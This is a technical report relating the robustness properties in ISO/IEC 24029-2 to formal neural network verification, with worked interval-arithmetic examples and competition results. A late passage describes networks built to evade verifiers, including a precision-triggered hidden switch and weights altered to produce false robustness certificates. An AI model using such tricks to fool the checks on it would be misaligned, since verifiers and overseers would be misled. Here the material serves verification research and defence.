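# How the robustness properties in ISO/IEC 24029-2 correspond to properties studied in neural network verification

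## The standard and the form of a verification question

ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, is an international standard on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a statement about a system holds in every case, whereas testing covers only the cases tried. Robustness is the ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance when circumstances change. The first edition appeared in August 2023, and ISO/IEC still list it as the published one. Subcommittee SC 42, the artificial intelligence group within the joint technical committee ISO/IEC JTC 1, wrote the standard in collaboration with JTC 21, the AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC.

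The standard is the second part of a series. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report that gives background and sorts existing methods into three groups: statistical methods, which measure performance on data sets; formal methods, which prove something over a whole domain; and empirical methods, which rely on field trials and expert judgement. Part 1 also warns that, although formal methods are good at showing that outputs remain stable when inputs vary, stability is neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness. For example, a classifier that gives every image the same wrong label is perfectly stable but not robust.

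Part 3, which covers statistical methods, exists only as a draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), dated 8 December 2025. Voting closed on 28 April 2026, and the ISO/IEC catalogue shows no later stage, so the text can still change. The draft restates Part 2's properties in different words and cites Part 2 as a normative reference, which makes some of Part 2's content binding on users of Part 3. According to the draft, formal methods can give guarantees but may leave some properties unsettled, while sampling-based methods give no guarantee but can range over the whole input space.

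Clause 5 of Part 2 describes four properties of a neural network:

- **Stability:** the extent to which the output stays the same while the inputs vary over a domain.
- **Sensitivity:** the extent to which the output varies when the inputs change.
- **Relevance:** the order of the inputs by their impact on the output.
- **Reachability:** whether an agent that the network controls can get into a given set of states in its environment.

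ISO/IEC call this set "not exhaustive" and expect that new robustness properties may turn up. The draft that went to a vote between July and October 2022 (ISO/IEC, 2022) did not yet include this caveat, and its list of defined terms included stability and sensitivity but not relevance or reachability.

The full text costs 135 Swiss francs. A free sample contains the defined terms and all of clause 5, but ends partway through clause 6.1, early in the material on network architectures and methods. Any claim in this report that the standard omits a notion therefore covers only the defined terms and clause 5, because the rest of clause 6, or clause 7 on the life cycle, could include it.

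The introduction to the standard describes three steps: an engineer builds a formal model of the system, defines a requirement mathematically, and applies a formal method to find out whether the system meets the requirement. The second step is difficult because Clause 5 gives the four properties in prose, without formulas, and no verification tool accepts prose. Somebody has to turn "the output remains the same" into a statement that is either true or false. The research literature has several ways to formalize each property, and some of them give different results for the same network.

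### A network as a function, and the query about it

The simplest kind of network for this purpose is a feed-forward one, in which numbers pass through a sequence of layers without looping back. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) represents such a network as a function f composed of its layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector z by a weight matrix W, adds a vector b, and applies an activation function to the result. The most common activation function in verification work is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that it is a linear function plus a constant in any region of inputs where no unit switches between its positive and zero sides.

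A small example is enough to show everything that matters about a query. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden units and two output scores:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- A = h1 + h2
- B = h1 − h2 + 1

The network predicts the class with the higher score. At the input (1, 0), both hidden units equal 1, so A = 2 and B = 1, and the network predicts class A.

A verification query is the question of whether a network f gives an output f(x) in a set Y of acceptable outputs for every input x in a region D. For a classifier, D is often the set of all inputs within a distance ε of a chosen input x0, and Y is the set of score vectors in which the original class has the highest score. In the example, each input can change by up to ε, so D is the square of side 2ε centred on (1, 0), and Y is the set of score pairs with A > B.

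The same question can be stated using the output reachable set f(D), which contains every output that the network can produce in one pass from an input in D. The answer is yes exactly when f(D) is a subset of Y. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) defines the satisfaction of a safety property this way. PyRAT is a verification tool from the French research institute CEA. "Reachable" here means only that some input in D leads to the output, and does not involve time or a sequence of actions.

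ISO/IEC give an example that fits the scheme. A network labels an image "car", and the question is whether changing the value of any one pixel can change the label. The region D is the set of all images that differ from the original in at most one pixel, and Y is the set of outputs whose highest score belongs to "car". D can be a union of boxes. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, it consists of 1,024 boxes, one for each pixel that might change, and with the usual 256 levels per colour channel it holds about 17 billion images. If two pixels may change, the number passes 10^20. Testing that many images one by one is impractical, which is why a proof that covers the whole region is useful.

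The answer to a verification question can depend on how the formula treats ties. Liu and colleagues require the wanted class to score strictly higher than every other. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) requires only that its score equal the maximum, so a tie counts as success. In the example network, the first tie appears when each input may move by 0.25, at the point (0.75, 0.25), where both scores are 1.5. For that region, the answer is no under the strict requirement and yes if ties are allowed. A prose requirement that the label "stays the same" does not specify how to treat ties.

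### One query worked by hand

Let each input move by up to 0.2, so that x1 lies in [0.8, 1.2] and x2 in [−0.2, 0.2]. Interval arithmetic is the way to bound the outputs that takes the least computation. It replaces every number with a lower and an upper bound. Lemesle and colleagues list the rules. The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d]. The negative of [a, b] is [−b, −a]. Because ReLU never decreases, it maps [a, b] to [max(0, a), max(0, b)].

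The sum x1 + x2 and the difference x1 − x2 then both lie in [0.6, 1.4]. ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, so h1 and h2 also lie in [0.6, 1.4]. Adding their intervals gives a range for A. B is lowest when h1 is smallest and h2 is largest, which gives 0.6 − 1.4 + 1 = 0.2, and highest when h1 is largest and h2 is smallest, which gives 1.4 − 0.6 + 1 = 1.8.

| Quantity | Layer-by-layer intervals | Exact range |
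|---|---|---|
| h1 | [0.6, 1.4] | [0.6, 1.4] |
| h2 | [0.6, 1.4] | [0.6, 1.4] |
| A | [1.2, 2.8] | [1.6, 2.4] |
| B | [0.2, 1.8] | [0.6, 1.4] |

The intervals for A and B overlap, so this calculation does not rule out an input that gives A = 1.2 and B = 1.8, which would change the label. The method therefore cannot determine whether the label always stays the same.

The exact ranges in the right-hand column prove that class A wins everywhere in the region. Both hidden units stay positive there, so the ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged and the scores simplify to A = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1 and B = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) + 1 = 2·x2 + 1. The lowest possible A is 1.6, and the highest possible B is 1.4.

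The output intervals are too wide because interval arithmetic bounds h1 and h2 separately, as if they could take their extreme values independently. To reach A = 1.2, both hidden units would have to be 0.6 at the same input. But h1 = 0.6 requires x1 = 0.8 and x2 = −0.2, and at that input h2 is 1.0. The resulting box has four times the area of the true output reachable set. Lemesle and colleagues illustrate the same weakness with a single variable: for x between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic bounds x − x by [−2, 2], although it is always zero.

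There are two ways to fix this within interval arithmetic. The first is to bound the difference of the scores directly. A − B equals 2·h2 − 1, since h1 cancels, and with h2 in [0.6, 1.4] the difference lies in [0.2, 1.8], which is positive. Szász and colleagues include this step in their formulation by adding a final layer that computes such differences. The second is to divide the square into 25 equal smaller squares and run the original interval calculation on each. Every smaller square then yields a proof. In the worst one, at the corner with the smallest x1 and the largest x2, A is at least 1.52 and B is at most 1.48. This takes 25 calculations instead of one for two inputs, and the same grid on ten inputs would have nearly ten million cells.

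Now let each input move by up to 0.3. The region contains the input (0.7, 0.3), where h1 = 1.0 and h2 = 0.4, so A = 1.4 and B = 1.6, and the label changes. This one input settles the query, and anyone can check it by running the network once. The interval calculation gives A in [0.8, 3.2] and B in [−0.2, 2.2]. These ranges overlap, as they did for the earlier region where the label is constant, so overlap alone does not show whether the label can change. The true boundary is 0.25, where the tie above occurs, but the plain interval method stops producing proofs at 0.125.

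### Soundness, completeness and the three possible results

ISO/IEC name three possible results of a formal method: a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. The hand calculation produced all three. A method is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample.

Interval arithmetic is sound because the interval computed at each layer contains all values that can occur there. The final box therefore contains all of f(D), so if the box lies inside Y, f(D) does too. The method is not complete, because the box may extend outside Y even when f(D) does not. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explanations for neural networks, gives the same account of methods that use over-approximations (sets that are deliberately too large), where loose bounds lead to a "don't know" about a true statement.

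The literature defines completeness in different ways that are not interchangeable. Szász and colleagues call a method complete if it returns "true" for every true property. A program that answers "true" to every query meets that definition but is useless because it is unsound. Liu and colleagues require that a complete solver never return "unknown" and that every "violated" be correct. They treat termination, the guarantee of finishing in finitely many steps, as a separate requirement. A program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound under all these definitions, so soundness alone is little evidence that a tool is useful.

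Complete methods for ReLU networks usually use branch and bound, which runs a fast sound method first and, if the result is inconclusive, splits the problem into cases and tries again on each. The cases can be smaller input regions, as with the 25 squares, but many tools split on a hidden unit, with one case for negative input to the unit and one for positive input. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) contains a short proof that this procedure is sound and complete. The cases cover every possibility, so proving all of them proves the whole property, and the procedure checks each counterexample before reporting it. Once the sign of every unit's input is fixed, the remaining problem is linear and can be solved exactly. The process ends because the number of units is finite, but it can take very long, since n units have up to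 2^n combinations of signs. Deciding such queries exactly is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

In practice, researchers phrase the query in reverse, as a search for a counterexample. At the annual competition for verification tools, each query is a file in the VNN-LIB format that describes what a counterexample would look like (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The answer "unsat", short for unsatisfiable, means that no such input exists and the property holds, while "sat" means that the tool has found one.

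| Result in the standard | Answer in the competition | Instance in the example network |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | unsat | Inputs move by 0.2, exact ranges |
| Counterexample | sat, with the input | Inputs move by 0.3, input (0.7, 0.3) |
| Inconclusive | unknown or timeout | Inputs move by 0.2, intervals for A and B |

The 2026 results show roughly how often each outcome occurs. The main track had 3,373 queries. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound, answered 3,164 of them correctly, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, and gave one incorrect answer. About 6 percent remained unresolved within the time limits. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples by following gradients, then tries two forms of bound propagation without splitting, first a plain one and then one that optimises its bounds. It found 1,007 counterexamples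 but only 544 proofs. Part of the gap may come from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, but an incomplete method would be expected to miss proofs far more often than counterexamples.

These "proofs" are weaker than the word suggests. An "unsat" answer in the competition comes without a certificate that a second program could check. Ladner and colleagues do not generally know the true answer, so they accept "unsat" unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. Tools do have bugs, and even NeuralSAT, which ranked well, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a counterexample, against 2,637 correct ones. The organisers name checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

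Counterexamples are easier to check, though rounding complicates the check. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that exceeded the stated limits by a small tolerance, which changes the question. In the example network, the label is constant when the inputs may move by 0.24. A checker that allowed an extra 0.02 would accept (0.74, 0.26), where A = 1.48 and B = 1.52, so both the proof and the "counterexample" would count as correct. Since 2026, the input must obey its limits exactly. If the outputs miss their condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof.

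Every proof of this kind is also limited because the function f in the query uses exact real numbers, while the computer that runs the network rounds. In single precision, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes out as 0 instead of 1. Careful tools round their own bounds outwards so that these still enclose the exact value, but the deployed network's output can differ from that value. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be sound for the exact function and still fail to bound the outputs of the deployed network. In what follows from clause 5, "proof" is best read as a proof about the mathematical model produced by the first of the standard's three steps.

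### Three grades of correspondence

This report compares properties from the standard and from research as statements about the same network and the same inputs. The correspondence is **exact** if every network and region satisfies either both statements or neither. It is **one-way** if one statement implies the other but is not implied by it. It is **loose** if the statements match only after someone chooses something the standard does not specify, such as a distance, a threshold or a method of scoring inputs.

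The example network illustrates each case. "Every input in D gets A > B" and "the output reachable set f(D) lies inside the set of score pairs with A > B" are equivalent by definition, so the correspondence is exact. If the interval for A lies above the interval for B, the label is constant, but the converse is false because at 0.2 the label is constant and the intervals overlap. "The score for A does not vary much near (1, 0)" is too vague to be true or false. When the inputs may move by 0.2, the score ranges from 1.6 to 2.4, a spread of 0.8, which passes if the permitted variation is 1 and fails if it is 0.5.

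## Domains and criteria beside input regions and queries

ISO/IEC 24029-2 pairs each of the four properties with a criterion. A property describes how a network behaves, for example that its output stays the same. A criterion is the rule that decides whether the property holds on a stated domain. The two need separate names because a property can be an open question. For example, a stability property may take the form "What is the largest stable domain?", which no single proof or counterexample can answer. A criterion can be true or false because it specifies both a domain and an expected behaviour. These correspond to the region D and the set Y of acceptable outputs in a verification query.

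### What a criterion must contain

In ISO and IEC documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Clause 5 asks for more in some criteria than in others:

| Criterion | Required contents ("shall") | Recommended contents ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | The value spaces of the domain and of the output, and the expected property | None |
| Sensitivity | The domain and the sensitivity thresholds | None |
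| Relevance | None | The domain and the expected results, or at least a method for evaluating the results |
| Reachability | None | A given set of initial states for which the criterion holds |

ISO/IEC 24029-2 requires engineers to report the domain with a stability result, but only recommends doing so with a relevance result. For reachability, engineers can also leave the set of initial states unspecified and use a formal method to compute it.

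Engineers may use stability, sensitivity and relevance criteria to compare networks. ISO/IEC then set three conditions: the networks perform the same task, the criterion covers the same domain, and it proves the same objective. The same-domain condition is easy to break by accident. The example network from the previous section keeps its label on squares around (1, 0) as long as each input moves by less than 0.25. If another network's limit is 0.3, the two limits describe different domains. Testing both networks at a fixed 0.27 meets the condition, and in that test the example network fails and the other passes.

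Differences in units can break the condition less visibly. An image file stores each pixel as a whole number i from 0 to 255, and a program rescales these numbers before the network receives them. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) lists three rescalings that popular software applies to the same image collection: i/255 − 0.5, 2i/255 − 1, and i minus an average. If each rescaled value may move by 0.01, a pixel can change by up to two levels under the first, by one level under the second, and not at all under the third. Testing three networks "at 0.01", each with a different rescaling, would therefore cover three different domains.

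### Finite domains and continuous boxes

In the standard, a domain is a set of possible inputs described by attributes of the environment. In a face capture example, these attributes include a face size of at least 40 by 40 pixels, more than 70 percent of the face in view, and a range of camera angles. An input region, by contrast, is a set of lists of numbers, and it is hard to write "70 percent of the face is visible" as limits on pixel values. The standard allows for this by letting engineers verify against "relevant proxy specifications", and a box around an image is one such proxy.

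A proxy usually contains more inputs than the engineer intended. Clause 5.1 gives the example of a car image rotated by up to 5 degrees. The rotated images depend only on the angle, so they trace a curve through the space of all images. The smallest box around that curve also contains many images that are not rotations of the original. A proof over the box covers all the rotations, but a counterexample from the box may not be one of these rotations.

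ISO/IEC define a bounded domain as a set with a finite number of objects, such as all 8-bit colour images of a given size. The interval from 0 to 1 is bounded in the mathematical sense, but it is an unbounded domain under this definition because it contains infinitely many numbers. The definition does not rule out verification over continuous boxes. ISO/IEC require that clearly defined attributes determine the domain and recommend that those attributes be bounded, which a pixel value between 0 and 1 satisfies. This is firmer than the 2022 draft, where ISO/IEC wrote only that a domain needs clearly defined attributes "to be of practical use".

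A verifier can replace a very large finite domain with a box that encloses it. If each pixel in a 28 by 28 greyscale image can move up or down by at most two levels, each has five possible values, provided none starts within two levels of pure black or white. The domain then contains 5^784 images, or about 10^548, but the box needs only 784 intervals, one per pixel.

Every one of those images lies inside the box, so a proof over the box covers all of them. The converse fails because a property can hold for every valid input in the box but not for every point in it. The example network, which assigns label A exactly when x1 − x2 exceeds 0.5, shows this. If each input can move by up to 0.3 around (1, 0) but only multiples of 0.2 are valid, the square contains nine valid inputs. All nine get label A, since x1 − x2 is at least 0.6. The verifier can still return the counterexample (0.72, 0.28),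 where B scores 1.56 and A scores 1.44. That point is not valid, and rounding it to the nearest valid input gives (0.8, 0.2), where A scores 1.6 and B scores 1.4.

Bu and colleagues measured how often real tools find counterexamples that disappear after rounding. All ten verification methods they analysed searched a continuous space, and only two accounted for rounding to whole numbers. The verifier Planet found counterexamples for all of its test images, but after rounding only 46 percent of the images still had one. For MIPVerify, run on its own demonstration example, the share fell from 42 percent to zero. These were small trials with default settings, so the percentages are weak evidence about other networks. They do show why a tool that is complete for the continuous problem can be incomplete for the finite one, because it can return a point that is not an image and leave the question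 about images open. Even if the rounded point is not a counterexample, the finite domain is not proven safe, because another image in the box might change the label.

Rounding matters more when the box is small. According to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), rounding rarely spoils an attack that shifts pixel values by 10 percent of their range, but it can spoil one that makes much smaller changes. The paper's remedy is to round the result and then search nearby images with whole-number pixel values, changing one pixel at a time.

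### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

A computer can represent only finitely many numbers, so a deployed network has a finite input region even when its inputs are not pixels. The square of side 0.4 around (1, 0) contains infinitely many points but only about 10^16 pairs of single-precision numbers. Szász and colleagues define verification for deployed networks over the points in the ball that the machine can represent, and these points form a bounded domain in the standard's sense.

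Rounding changes the function as well as the region, and the change to the function can stop a proof in real numbers from carrying over. Suppose the example network is modified to add 2^24 to the hidden value h2 and subtract it again before computing the scores. In exact arithmetic this changes nothing, and class A still wins whenever the inputs move by at most 0.2. In single precision, neighbouring numbers just above 2^24 are 2 apart, so h2 is rounded to 0 if it was at most 1 and to 2 if it was larger. Class B then wins on half of the square, even though the proof is correct for exact arithmetic.

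The standard's introduction calls for a model that "precisely captures all possible behaviours of the system". Read literally, this excludes a model in real numbers if the system is the deployed program, but clause 5 does not require anyone to state which arithmetic the criterion refers to.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested how much this matters in practice. The tool under test approves an image if the winning score leads every other score by more than the lead could shrink within a given distance. It computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked correctness proof, so any false approval must come from rounding in the network itself. Murray searched for false approvals on three ordinarily trained image classifiers, in two ways:

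- **Any single-precision input:** false approvals exist, but only at distances between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6, far too small to matter.
- **8-bit images at the usual test distances:** the search found none.

Murray then altered the network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by adding a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the tool still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of the approved images, the search found a valid 8-bit image within the approved distance that the network classified differently. A similar change to a network for small colour photographs produced 370 false approvals, 7.9 percent of the total. These are minimum counts because the search can miss cases. Real arithmetic looks like a tolerable simplification at ordinary distances for networks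 that their users trained themselves, but it is a poor one when the weights come from someone with a reason to cheat.

Szász and colleagues built a network with a hidden switch that reacts to numerical precision. The network's accuracy is 98.11 percent in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent in 32-bit arithmetic. Ten configurations of well-known verifiers were each tested on a switch set for a precision other than their own, and none detected it.

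Even specifying floating-point arithmetic does not fully determine the function a network computes. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) compared five implementations of the same type of layer within one software library and found that each produced a different pattern of rounding errors. Jia and Rinard concluded that the usual definition of robustness does not specify which function it applies to.

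Toolmakers have started to close this gap. Lemesle and colleagues state that PyRAT's results refer to real arithmetic, though its outward rounding works only on ordinary processors and users can switch it off for speed. Version 1.0 of the VNN-LIB query format gave users no way to specify the arithmetic, but *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) requires every query to declare a number type for each input and output. The type "float32" specifies single precision, while "real" lets the tool reason in real numbers, at the risk that its answer is wrong for the deployed network.

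### One sample or a whole domain

Two passages of clause 5 appear to conflict. Clause 5.1 ties a local robustness property to one sample from the test dataset and states that the guarantee does not extend to other samples. Clause 5.3.2 says that a stability criterion must establish a property on a domain, "not just for a specific set of examples". A quick reader could conclude that local properties never satisfy a stability criterion, although ISO/IEC 24029-2 notes that people more commonly verify local properties.

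Treating the ball around the sample as a domain resolves the conflict. The domain's attributes are the pixel values, each within a fixed distance of the corresponding value in the sample, and in the case above it contains about 10^548 images. Clause 5.3.2 excludes running a network on a list of inputs and reporting that every result was correct, but it does not exclude a proof over a small region.

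Whether a proof meets the criterion therefore depends on the domain the engineer declares. A proof over one ball is enough if that ball is the declared domain. But if the domain is every road scene the car may encounter, proofs over ten thousand balls around test images cover only part of it, and the clause expressly excludes results that hold only on a subset, such as the validation data.

A ball can also contain inputs that are not among the standard's "possible inputs". For example, a ball around a photograph includes patterns of noise that no camera would produce. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) distinguishes local robustness over unconstrained inputs from versions that admit only inputs satisfying a constraint or following a distribution, and notes that tools based on automated reasoning assume the unconstrained version. A proof over the whole ball covers the possible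 inputs in it, but a counterexample may be an input that never occurs, so the implication again holds in only one direction.

The gaps between balls are a bigger problem. In the example network, the label is A throughout the square around (1, 0) in which each input moves by less than 0.25, and B throughout the square of the same size around (1, 1). Points with x1 = 1 and x2 between 0.25 and 0.75 lie in neither square. The label switches somewhere in that gap, but the two proofs do not show where. Larger squares would not help, because the label would no longer be constant within them.

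For images, the gaps between neighbourhoods take up nearly the whole input domain. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le et al., 2022) measured the distance between pairs of MNIST images of the same digit, taking the largest difference at any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. For every digit, even the closest pair was clearly more than 0.05 apart, and 0.05 was the largest distance used in the 2021 verification competition. Neighbourhoods of the training images covered none of the test images. The paper also gives an example in which a misclassified image is only 0.2 from a training image, while the test image that the training image was meant to represent is much further away. Any ball around the training image large enough to reach that test image would include the misclassified one, so robustness could not be proved over it.

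Their alternative is to group inputs by which hidden units they switch on or off. For the digit 1, they verified such a region over the entire input space, and it contains 84 percent of the test images of that digit. However, the region fits the standard badly because it is described by the network's internal units rather than by attributes of the environment. Another network would produce a different region, so the two networks would fail the condition of a common domain.

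The alternative is a global property, which ISO/IEC describe as a guarantee over all possible inputs. They consider it practical where each input has a meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance, because engineers can state valid ranges for quantities such as speed and distance. For images, covering the input space with boxes is not a feasible way to establish a global property, because filling the space of 28 by 28 images would take 10^784 boxes that each let every pixel move by 0.05.

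### What the engineer still has to choose

A criterion can contain everything that clause 5 requires and still not be a query. Three choices remain, and each can reverse the answer for the example network:

| Choice | Option and result | Other option and result |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, with a limit of 0.3 | Largest change of any input: the label can change | Euclidean distance: the label stays the same |
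| Reference output for score A, with a tolerance of 0.5 and inputs moving by 0.2 | The network's own output, 2.0: within tolerance | A measured true value, 1.7: outside tolerance |
| Arithmetic, for the version with 2^24 and inputs moving by 0.2 | Real numbers: the label stays the same | Single precision: the label can change |

The choice of distance matters more as the number of input values grows. On a 28 by 28 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.3 on the largest change to any pixel allows all pixels to shift together by up to 76 grey levels. A limit of 0.3 on the Euclidean distance allows a shift of only two.

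For the reference output, ISO/IEC write that a stability criterion relies on existing information about the expected output, but they do not specify how that information enters the formula. Murray defines robustness relative to the network's own prediction, so a wrong prediction that stays the same counts as robust. Murray separately reports the share of images that are both certified and correctly classified. For networks that predict a number, *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) includes the target value and the largest tolerable deviation in the specification itself.

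Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that standards leave too many choices of this kind to the reader. They separate "robustness of what", the performance that must stay stable, from "robustness to what", the changes the system must withstand. The first corresponds to Y in a verification query and the second to D. A stability criterion already requires the engineer to state both, so Part 2 is less vague in this respect than their general complaint suggests. They are criticising the broader set of standards meant to support the EU's AI Act, and they note that Part 2 had not become a European standard when they wrote.

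One reply is that a horizontal standard, which applies across all sectors, has to leave such choices to the application. The paper's own comparison of two studies that use neural networks to detect disease in medical images supports this. In the kidney cancer study, the researchers tested robustness with six kinds of deliberate attack. In the tuberculosis study, they trained the network on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. A fixed list of disturbances that suited one study would not have tested the kind of robustness the other examined. Tamponi and colleagues accept that horizontal standards are useful for principles and terms, and propose domain-specific standards beneath them, with a shared repository of methods that providers can help to update.

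The reply is convincing for the domain and the thresholds, because their right values depend on the use. It is weaker for the arithmetic, the distance and the reference output, because a standard can require people to state their choices without dictating them. Clause 5 already requires engineers to state sensitivity thresholds but lets them set the values, and Roy and colleagues treat number types the same way. Adding these three items to the list of required contents would not tie the standard to any sector. A European text could also include them. The *AI trustworthiness framework* project at DIN, Germany's national standards body, began work on a part about robustness on 4 August 2026.

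## Stability and local robustness

Stability is the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change. In clause 5.3 of ISO/IEC 24029-2, the criterion for a classifier is that "a particular decision holds for every input in the domain". For a regression network, which predicts a number instead of a label, the criterion is that the regression "remains stable on the domain". The classifier criterion translates directly into mathematics, but the regression criterion uses the word "stable" to explain stability, so the engineer has to choose a formula for it.

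### A constant label on the domain

Let class(x) be the label with the highest score at input x. The criterion for a classifier then states that some label c satisfies class(x) = c for every x in D. Local robustness at a sample x0 states that class(x) = class(x0) for every x within distance ε of x0. If D is that ball around x0, the two statements are equivalent:

- Suppose the criterion holds. The ball contains its own centre, so class(x0) = c. Every other input in the ball also gets label c, which is the label of x0.
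- Suppose local robustness holds. Take c to be class(x0). Every input in the ball then gets label c.

The argument requires only that D contain x0, so it also works for a box, a set of rotated images or any other region around the sample. The correspondence is exact once the engineer has decided how to treat ties.

It also depends on reading "a particular decision" as "some decision, the same everywhere". If the phrase means a label the engineer chooses in advance, the criterion also requires the network to give x0 that label. The two readings agree in clause 5.1's local robustness example because it starts from an image that the network correctly classifies as a car.

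A verifier checks the criterion using the margin, which is the score of class c minus the highest score of any other class. The label is constant on D exactly when the margin is positive at every input in D, counting ties as failures. Equivalently, for each rival class j, the score of c minus the score of j must be positive throughout D. A proof needs a positive lower bound on every such difference, while a single input where one difference is zero or negative is a counterexample. This is why Ladner and colleagues require competition files for networks with k classes to encode robustness as a list of k − 1 alternatives, one for each rival class that could win.

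The example network has only one rival class, and the margin for class A is 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) − 1. If each input moves by up to ε from (1, 0), the smallest value of x1 − x2 is 1 − 2ε, so for ε up to 0.5 the smallest margin is 1 − 4ε. This is positive for every ε below 0.25.

### Three formulas for regression

Suppose the network predicts a single number f(x), and d is the tolerance. At least three formulas fit the phrase "remains stable on the domain":

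- **Reference:** every output lies within d of a reference value r.
- **Pairwise:** any two outputs lie within d of each other.
- **Interval:** every output lies between fixed limits l and u.

The 2026 competition included queries of the first and third kinds. In one benchmark, one network generates a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance, and another estimates the distance from the image. The estimate must stay close to the requested distance, which serves as the reference. In a benchmark from the aerospace company Collins, networks predict the remaining life of aircraft components, and some queries require the prediction to stay in a fixed range whenever the sensor readings are in given ranges.

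The reference and pairwise formulas differ by a factor of up to two. Let r be the network's own output at a sample x0 in D. If any two outputs are within d of each other, then every output is within d of f(x0), so the pairwise formula implies the reference formula with the same tolerance. In the other direction the tolerance doubles, because two outputs can lie on opposite sides of the reference:

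|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ |f(x) − r| + |r − f(x′)| ≤ 2d

Score A in the example network reaches this limit. The score is 2.0 at the centre and ranges from 1.6 to 2.4 when the inputs move by up to 0.2. Every output is within 0.4 of the reference, but two outputs can be 0.8 apart. With a tolerance of 0.5, the score therefore satisfies the reference formula but not the pairwise one. For some other functions, such as ReLU(x1 − 1), the factor is one. This function is 0 at (1, 0) and ranges from 0 to 0.2 on the same square, so both formulas need a tolerance of 0.2.

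The reference formula is the case of the interval formula where l = r − d and u = r + d. The pairwise formula holds exactly when all the outputs fit in some interval of width d, wherever that interval lies. A network that predicts about 50 everywhere passes the pairwise test even if the right answer is 10.

The formulas also differ in how easily an engineer can write them as queries for a verification tool. The reference and interval formulas fit an ordinary query, with one input and a set of acceptable outputs. The pairwise formula compares the network's outputs at two inputs, so it applies the same network twice. Version 1.0 of the VNN-LIB query format could not express such a property, but version 2.0 can. If the network has a single output, an engineer can also find the output variation by bounding the highest and lowest outputs separately and subtracting.

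For regression, Clause 5.3 corresponds only loosely to the properties studied in neural network verification, because it does not settle which formula to use. Its sample question, "is the variation under this threshold?", suggests the pairwise formula, but its reliance on information about the expected output suggests a reference or an interval.

The draft of Part 3 distinguishes stability from sensitivity differently. It defines stability as the ability to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations", and describes sensitivity as the ability to keep outputs within a certain neighbourhood. This definition of stability matches Part 2's criterion for labels but is much stricter for numbers, because the output must be constant. For example, Score A equals 2·x1 near (1, 0), so it is unstable there at every radius. Under the draft's definitions, all three regression formulas with a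 positive tolerance would describe sensitivity instead of stability.

### Four definitions in the research literature

Researchers also use "robust" for properties that are not equivalent. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, distinguish four definitions, each associated with a way of training networks. All four concern the inputs x within distance ε of a sample x̂:

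| Definition | Condition for every such x |
|---|---|
| Classification robustness | The true label of x̂ has the highest score at x |
| Strong classification robustness | The network gives the true label a probability greater than η |
| Standard robustness | The output at x is within δ of the output at x̂ |
| Lipschitz robustness | The outputs at x and x̂ differ by at most L times the distance between x and x̂ |

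Classification robustness is the closest to ISO/IEC 24029-2's criterion for classifiers. It holds exactly when the predicted label is constant on the ball and correct at x̂. It is therefore stronger than stability, since a stable network can still misclassify x̂. Standard robustness is ISO/IEC 24029-2's reference formula for regression, with the network's own output at x̂ as the reference.

Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if η is at least 0.5, since no other label can then have a higher probability. Casadio and colleagues mention η = 0.52 as a value in use. The implication fails at η = 0.4, because the true label could have probability 0.42 while another label has 0.50.

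Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = εL, because no input in the ball is further than ε from x̂. The converse fails because standard robustness allows the output to change by δ however close the input is to x̂. For example, a small ReLU network can compute the function 1 − ReLU(1 − 100·|x|), which is 0 at x = 0, rises to 1 at |x| = 0.01 and stays there. With ε = 0.1, it satisfies standard robustness at 0 for δ = 1. Lipschitz robustness with L = 10 would allow a change of only 0.01 at x = 0.001, where the actual change is 0.1. Casadio and colleagues make the stronger claim that some models with standard robustness are not Lipschitz robust for any L. That is true of functions in general, but not of ReLU networks, which have finitely many linear pieces and therefore a maximum slope.

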